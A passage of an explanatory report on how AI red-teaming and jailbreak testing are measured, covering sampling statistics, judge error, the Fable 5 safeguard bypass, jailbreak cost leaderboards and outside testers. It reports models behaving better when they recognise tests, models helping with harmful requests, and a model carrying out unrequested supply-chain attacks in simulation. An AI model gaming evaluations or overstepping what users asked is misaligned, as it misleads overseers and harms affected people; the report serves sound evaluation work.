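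The Microsoft researchers show how a published comparison failed the first condition. It reported that a new attack method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests and an older one for only 31%. But the new method had 392 tries at each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising response, while the older one was judged on a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. The same attack on the same model could score 1% or 98%, depending on how many tries are counted. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to judging a medical treatment by comparing two-year survival in one group of patients with three-year survival in another.

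They also reran 160 plain requests from an earlier study on a Llama 2 model. The earlier study had reported 31% success with one try per request. With 50 tries each and no jailbreak, they got at least one response scored as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of the earlier study's 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two teams scored responses differently, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repetition.

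The test can also fail to measure what it is meant to. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity.

Errors in scoring are harder to spot. Testers often use another AI model to judge whether a response is harmful. If two systems both give harmful responses half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses, the measured rates can still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge may be too lenient with one system and too strict with the other. In one published example, a rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge scored the same attack at 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

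A lenient judge can also produce a clean result. If it misses half of the harmful responses, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses after 520 clean prompts doubles from 0.57% to about 1.15%. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses will record more failures, which Kaur notes can make a rare category common enough to test. But a clean result then covers borderline responses as well as dangerous ones, and the developer has to report it that way.

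Even with a perfect judge, comparing two models' harm rates takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Red-teamers who only want to find examples of harmful behavior can ignore most of these problems, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, because one real example is useful however many tries it took.

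### Related prompts and repeated samples

Testers often write a few dozen basic requests and then vary the wording. If the model refuses one version, it will probably refuse similar ones, so each extra version adds less information than a new request would. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ measures how similar their results are. With 25 versions of each request and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaplan avoids the problem by treating six paraphrases of a question as a single unit.

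It also matters whether a report counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic generated five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. Readers can therefore estimate what share of prompts sometimes produced a bad response, but not how often users would receive one.

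The difference can be large because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, and at least once to 74% of them when each was sent 10,000 times. The other models showed the same pattern. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A red team that sends each request once will therefore miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful response.

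This experiment involved more than three million responses per model, so computing power doesn't keep testers from reaching Kaur's 100,000. They fall short because they don't have that many independent requests.

Angell and colleagues also found a more efficient way to estimate how often a model gives a rare response to a given request. They alter the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, draw responses from the altered version, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used a related method to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of very rare events, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work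 of altering the model.

These methods overcome part of Kaur's limit, but not the part that matters most for attacks. Yang and colleagues measure how often a model produces a given kind of output in response to one fixed input, but an attacker can choose among countless inputs. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that methods that search over inputs often find none that trigger the rarest target behaviors, and so return an estimate of zero. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models, and their method requires white-box access.

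### Tests unlike real use

The upper limit applies only to the kind of request the tester sampled. If real users send different requests, the limit doesn't cover them unless there is some reason to think the model responds to both alike. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another popular test set, with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. But the real requests came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts resemble attackers' prompts. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

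A model's settings can also differ between the test and the product. Kaplan's experiments included a model that can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning switched on, a version trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a version trained only on correct advice. The effects of the harmful training were clear when reasoning was switched off. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so a clean result from a test with full reasoning may not apply to the product they sell. Developers also update models without changing their names, so a clean result for last month's version may not hold for the current one.

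### Models that recognize a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models and found signals in all six that separated test prompts from real conversations better than chance. The signals may partly reflect style, since the test prompts came from benchmarks whose questions don't look like ordinary chat. At least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that it suspected a test, so reading the responses is a poor way to tell whether a model has noticed.

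Developers have found that their own models sometimes recognize tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested and did not always express it. In its report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

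Researchers disagree about how much this awareness changes models' behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested also refused more often and earned inflated safety scores. In other experiments it cites, researchers changed how readily models complied with harmful requests by manipulating their internal signals of being tested. But Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured.

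Even a modest chance of this behavior limits what a clean result can prove. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of detecting the test and behaving well throughout. It will then pass at least 20% of the time, however many prompts the test includes. An acceptable model can't pass more than 100% of the time, so a clean result is at most five times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. The regulator who needed a factor of 100 could not get it from this test. Positive controls don't solve the problem if the real model detects the test and the control model doesn't.

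More realistic tests might help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool the institute built to imitate real working environments. Souly (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, reported that no model tested with such a tool could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators increasingly need to look inside models, especially when testing for deception. Test recognition may be a smaller problem for jailbreak tests, because a real attacker's prompts can look as suspicious to the model as a tester's.

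### Attackers who search for the weakest point

A harm rate describes what happens when requests arrive at random. Ordinary use is roughly like that, but an attacker searches for a request that works and then reuses it. Suppose a model refuses 99,999 of every 100,000 phrasings of a dangerous request. A user who picks a phrasing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting help. An attacker who has found the exception may get help almost every time, and so may anyone the attacker shares it with. A universal jailbreak is worse, because the same method works for many kinds of forbidden request.

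Skilled campaigns come closer to what attackers do, but their failures may not be independent, because testers read the same research and try many of the same methods. If there is a 20% chance that an unsafe model's weakness is of a kind none of them would think to look for, their combined failures can raise the odds that the model is safe by a factor of five at most, just as with a model that recognizes the test. Hiring a sixth team with the same training won't change this limit, but a team with a different background might. Comparing what two teams find can also help estimate how much both have missed.

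For deliberate misuse, it is often better to estimate the effort needed to find the first working jailbreak than the average harm rate.

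## Do systems that pass their tests withstand later attacks?

The public record covers only a handful of well-defended AI systems. They withstood most of what their first testers tried, but later attackers succeeded with new methods or with narrower attacks than those testers had looked for. Evaluators have also estimated how many hours or dollars an attack takes, which is more informative than knowing only that a model passed.

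### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic protects its most capable models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block replies that look dangerous. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it uses a written "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content to generate their training examples. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking the early versions, and very few found a universal jailbreak. By January 2026, red-teamers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defenses over more than 1,700 hours without finding one, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. They did find narrower jailbreaks.

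The attempts averaged about 31 seconds each, so most were probably single prompts within longer campaigns. Each campaign counts as only one trial, so the number of attempts probably overstates the number of trials.

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Nobody could have inferred from the January result how long such defenses would last against a new method, though it is still a fair record of what those testers achieved in 1,700 hours.

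### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. The British institute made some progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Altogether, governments, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company said at launch that it probably couldn't completely prevent universal jailbreaks and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

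Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners received Mythos 5, to use for defensive cybersecurity. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, reported a way around these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in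 real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He considered any bypass serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix this one or withdraw the model.

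Unnamed officials went further in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details.

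In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (reported by S&P Global, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* also gave the government's general concern some support from outside the administration, arguing that if people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, the danger could be large enough to prompt government intervention in other technologies.

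Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its June 12 statement, it said it had seen a demonstration of the technique identifying a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30, it also acknowledged the exploit code, but reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had obtained the defensive work that security staff do every day (finding, fixing and testing), which she did not consider a bypass. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 cybersecurity professionals had signed an open letter against the export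 controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Kahn also gave the counterargument that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in other people's software.

The published evidence suggests the bypass was minor. If Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the most alarming output, attackers gained little by getting it from Fable 5. But this evidence comes mostly from Anthropic and an expert it consulted. Anthropic also reports that government researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The officials quoted by Fox may have had a broader finding in mind. Yet the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter for this one technique and promised closer cooperation. That would be an odd response if the bypass had exposed everything Mythos 5 can do.

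Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. The new filter stopped the technique, but Anthropic admitted that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* pointed out that the model itself could still find the same vulnerabilities. Within months, Anthropic relaxed the restriction and allowed most of what the bypass had unlocked. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company allows the next version to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them.

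Amazon's finding does not contradict the bug bounty's result, because the bounty was about universal jailbreaks and Amazon found a narrow one. But officials had to decide what to do about a narrow jailbreak, and they could not judge how much harm it might do from the fact that 1,000 hours had produced no universal one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have since begun drafting a common severity scale. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria. It would now score high on the last, because the press has published it.

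### How long experts need

UK AISI times how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, a difference that UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts at 40-fold. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the government's summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

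The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and Davies calls time a rough measure. The team used a known public attack on the first model, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing it. The team probably also improved between the two tests, so the increase in time probably understates how much the safeguards improved. Specialists who do this work every day ran both tests, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed.

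The time needed to jailbreak a single model also varied greatly with the type of request. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, where the developer had put most of its effort, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A headline time for a model may therefore apply only to the requests it is best protected against. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

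Davies attributes the improvement mainly to this targeted investment. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. There has been much less progress on protecting models whose weights attackers can obtain.

These figures describe models from 2025. Davies expected attackers to keep improving too, because the institute's team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. The automated method of February 2026 fits this pattern.

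### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, estimates the effort in dollars. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, which attackers could combine in more than 100 million ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

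The researchers tried these combinations on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first ran each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were run on the full set of 72. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

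| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak in the random search | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by domain (without biology) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 | Above about $14,000 |
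| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 | Above about $14,000 |

The average cost is the amount the researchers spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding just one, assuming the attacker screens combinations cheaply before testing the promising ones in full. This estimate also gives less weight to near-duplicates, because variations of one trick exploit the same weakness.

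*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that the cost varied more than a hundredfold. The known costs range from $58 to $14,000, a factor of about 240, and the true gap could be larger because the cost for the two strongest models is unknown. The gap also depends on assumptions about the attacker. An attacker who skipped the cheap screening would pay $719 to $954 per domain for Grok 4.5, excluding biology, which reduces the known gap to about 15- to 20-fold. The order of the models stayed the same under all the assumptions that Timm and colleagues tried.

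The expert's combinations worked much more often than the random ones. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert mostly succeeded in the same places as the random search, so a cheap automated test was enough to show where these two models were weak.

### What "above $14,000" means

The $14,000 cost of breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is an estimate, and nobody actually paid it. Timm and colleagues applied the rule of three to the number of combinations that had failed, which gave them an upper limit on the success rate. From that limit they calculated the average cost of finding a successful combination by random search. If they had tried twice as many combinations without success, the estimate would have roughly doubled, although the models would have been no safer.

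The researchers report the same bound of about $14,200 for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Fable 5, because they found no universal jailbreak in either case. The bound is an average, so a lucky attacker could succeed for less.

FAR.AI's result covers only the kind of attack it tried, which follows a fixed script. It left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which it says can be particularly effective against the most robust models but cost much more to run. The British institute's automated method is one of these adaptive attacks. FAR.AI's scripts could therefore fail against two newer models even though the institute's team had broken every model it had tested by the time of Davies's talk. FAR.AI also tested only plain chat, not agents, and counted only universal jailbreaks, so a narrow bypass like Amazon's would not have affected the score.

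The automated scoring could have hidden some successes, because it missed 24% of them overall and 33% in biology when checked against 600 responses labeled by people. If it missed a third of the successes of every biology jailbreak, even one that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must have varied between jailbreaks, since the researchers recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the clean results in biology are less certain than the others. Missed successes probably don't explain why Claude and GPT did so much better than the other two, because people found no successful jailbreaks when they checked 200 responses from earlier Claude and GPT models.

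FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added the new cybersecurity filter. On August 7, Anthropic changed the biology filter so that it would divert about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). FAR.AI's biology result for Fable 5 therefore applies to the earlier filter. Updates can also leave old weaknesses in place. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but in every other domain it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

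### Cost as a measure of security

This record supports using red-teaming to measure how much time and money an attack takes, but gives little support for using it to certify that a system is secure. Tests that measured both revealed large differences between models and between the protected and unprotected parts of the same model. A certificate would have hidden these differences. The automated method of February 2026 would also soon have cast doubt on any certificate based on the January tests of Anthropic's classifiers.

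The effort needed to break a system can also fall suddenly. The first person to find a jailbreak may need weeks, but anyone who reads about it afterwards may need only minutes, as the institute's team did with the first of its two models. Testers therefore need to date each estimate of effort, describe the attackers it assumes, and repeat it when new methods appear.

FAR.AI's prices include only the fees for using the models, not the attacker's time, the tools FAR.AI had already built, or the chance that the developer notices and closes the account. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days partly to detect such attempts, so a real attack on Fable 5 might cost more than the fees. But $14,000 would not deter a well-funded criminal group or a government. The dangerous answers might also be less useful than they appear, because Timm and colleagues did not check whether they were accurate.

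Attackers can also switch models. If Fable 5 refuses a request, they can try Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI's random search found a universal jailbreak for every $58 it spent. Strong safeguards on one model do little to stop a crime if a less protected model can help with it just as well.

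## Do outside specialists find what internal teams miss?

Outside specialists have repeatedly found serious flaws in AI systems that their developers had also tested. In 2026, UK AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in two successive OpenAI models before release. Other outsiders found much less, sometimes in the same systems. Nobody knows how much internal teams typically miss, because they and outsiders rarely test the same version under the same conditions.

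### What each side brings

A developer's own red team can start months before release, look inside the model and ask the engineers how the safeguards work. It can also use more computing power than most outsiders could afford. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its public report on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years.

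In-house testers can be separate from the people who built the product. At Microsoft, the AI red team only looks for risks, and separate product teams develop the fixes, as Bullwinkel and colleagues explained in January 2025. The testers don't have to defend their own work, but their employer still wants to sell the product. Outsiders have no product to launch, although a firm that the developer pays may hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues think the public is right to be skeptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

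Outsiders may also know things that the company's staff don't. Majumdar and colleagues say that employees who red-team often have little training in law, ethics, history or culture, so they recommend mixed teams. Governments can add expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

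Governments also keep much of their knowledge about nuclear weapons secret, so a company may be unable to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one. Anthropic worked on nuclear safeguards with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Anthropic reports that the government supplied the subject knowledge and industry the technical skill.

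### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, refused hacking requests, using both real users' conversations and invented ones, and added a monitor to block dangerous answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak against these safeguards in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model worked as an agent over many steps.

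OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute to check had a configuration problem, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model without that confirmation.

Other expert red-teamers attacked GPT-5.5. In biology, they got the model itself to answer requests it should have refused, but a separate classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. By launch, the safeguards blocked every high-severity jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from these campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had dealt with the attacks it knew about, but not how well the safeguards would block new ones.

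OpenAI published more about its own testing of GPT-5.6, which it released in July. It tried its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With all the safeguards switched on, an attacker could complete 10% of the tasks early in testing and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With the blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83%, about as many as the model without a jailbreak. The low scores therefore came from the safeguards, not from the jailbreak damaging the model's abilities.

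Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the model for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it addressed everything they found before launch.

UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them in response to each set of findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. They often took only hours to develop and seemed to leave the model's hacking abilities intact. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

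This is strong evidence that an outside team can find what a well-funded internal effort misses. The institute had information that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback from the classifiers. An attacker without it would probably need longer. But OpenAI's staff had access to the same information, so it doesn't explain why the institute succeeded where OpenAI's automated search had largely failed.

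The comparison has gaps. OpenAI published a success rate only for its best automated jailbreak, so its staff may have found other weaknesses by hand. It also didn't state whether its internal tests came before, during or after the institute's. Some of the institute's jailbreaks may have exploited problems OpenAI already knew about. Still, the internal score of zero made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

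Being an outsider was not enough to break GPT-5.6, however. FAR.AI's fixed scripts produced no universal jailbreak of its flagship version that July.

### The government tests of 2025

ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user, is a clearer example of a product in which the developer had missed something. OpenAI tested it internally and launched it in July 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing center, had early access and later attacked the released product.

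OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in an OpenAI agent. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then combined its knowledge of conventional hacking and AI to develop an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

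These flaws reached the public despite OpenAI's testing. They also arose where AI and ordinary software interact, and testers who know only one of the two are likely to miss such flaws.

ChatGPT Agent's protections against biological misuse allow a comparison between outside groups. On a deliberately hard set of examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of the dangerous conversations, so the company knew that this layer was imperfect. OpenAI's system card for the product describes what three groups found:

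| Testers | Effort and access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 experienced red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | Pre-release version of the product | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial bypasses, which overcame some layers of defense but not all |
| UK AISI | Four rounds, with non-public policy text and the monitor's reasoning | Seven universal attacks |

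OpenAI patched all seven universal attacks. It reviewed the 16 high-risk submissions and either fixed the problem or decided that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI concluded that the product seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly. If OpenAI had hired only FAR.AI, it would have had good reason to feel reassured.

The institute's better results may reflect its access, time or skill, and the published figures don't separate these. Its first tests were also on an easier target, an older model with earlier safeguards. But the seven attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent too.

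The institute kept testing until OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and sent the company more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies and retraining its classifiers. Toward the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find universal attacks, and its attempts set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the institute, but would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. To test its banning process, OpenAI put two days of other red-teamers' conversations through its normal review, and staff banned every tester who had been active.

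Anthropic gave both governments' testers several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, and the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its defenses in September 2025.

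Anthropic's account shows that the government testers were useful, but not how much Anthropic's own team would have missed without them. It doesn't describe what Anthropic's staff had tried against each version, and some versions were early prototypes, in which any competent tester would expect to find flaws.

Most details of the 2025 tests come from the two companies, which chose what to publish and had reason to present the work as a success. The governments broadly supported the companies' account. NIST said CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited both companies with giving the institute the in-depth access it needed.

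### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both companies had already released the models, and each relaxed some outer safeguards so the other could study the models' own behavior.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic researchers Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used an automated tester to hold thousands of simulated conversations. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests when the models' instructions encouraged it. In most of these cases, a simple request was enough. On most of the tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best public models.

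OpenAI seems to have learned little from Anthropic's tests that it didn't already know. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the weaknesses generally matched problems its researchers were already working on, and that its reasoning models had also been the strongest in its own tests. It did value Anthropic's tests of less conventional situations, such as whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders, because these went beyond its usual priorities. The public gained more, since people outside OpenAI could now read a competitor's assessment of its models.

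In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, however, Claude was about as robust as o3 once the researchers allowed for the automated grader's mistakes. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them. But OpenAI's testers had written some of these conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models and replayed them to Claude unchanged, so a good score doesn't rule out weaknesses specific to Claude.

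Anthropic had a similar problem. Its researchers had designed their testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of all conversations. These errors made the most complex tests, such as those for deception, harder to interpret. Outsiders who don't know a system well can overlook its flaws and can also mistake problems with their own setup for flaws in the model.

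Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.1, made significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was better on both. GPT-5 came out about a month after Anthropic finished its tests, so the tests probably contributed little to that model.

Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organizing and require expertise in unfamiliar models. They suggest that developers publish their test materials instead, so that many outsiders can use them.

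### Companies without a red team

All these tests involved developers with their own specialists. A hospital or retailer that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may have none, so an outside tester could help it even if that tester is no better than a good internal team.

The company can't rely on the model developer's tests alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that two applications built on the same model may have very different vulnerabilities, depending on the data and software connected to it. The same model can also do much more damage when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

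Microsoft offers a partial parallel, since a separate team of specialists attacks the AI applications that its product teams build. By October 2024, these specialists had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. In one, they combined several weaknesses in an application to extract users' private data. In another, they found that a model's safeguards were much weaker for images than for text. But Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report what the product teams had already tested or found, so they can't show how much those teams had missed. Microsoft's product teams can also draw on more security expertise than a typical hospital can.

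Microsoft's testers found that simple techniques often worked as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. If this holds for ordinary applications, a competent tester could find many of the important flaws in a few days, and a smaller company would not need one of the few teams that can break a frontier model's safeguards. Microsoft has also publicly released PyRIT, the software it uses to automate parts of the work.

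### Why the gap is hard to measure

Outsiders often receive a system after the developer has fixed the flaws its own staff found. They then report only flaws the internal team missed or failed to fix, which can make outsiders look better than they are. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the internal team finds and fixes 90, and outsiders find 5 of the remaining 10. The internal team missed those five but found 18 times as many. Outsiders just as skilled as the internal team might even have found nothing, because the easy flaws were gone.

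Internal and outside teams also differ in access and time. Internal teams may work for months, while FAR.AI had 40 hours with ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI has received inside information from several developers, but most outside assessors still rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. The system may also change during the test. OpenAI adjusted GPT-5.6's safeguards throughout the month in which the four private organizations attacked them, so flaws reported in the first and fourth weeks may belong to different versions.

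An outsider may also be the first to publicly report a flaw without being the first to find it. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.) OpenAI hadn't necessarily overlooked the problem. Its own tests of GPT-5.6 had already found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things its user hadn't asked for.

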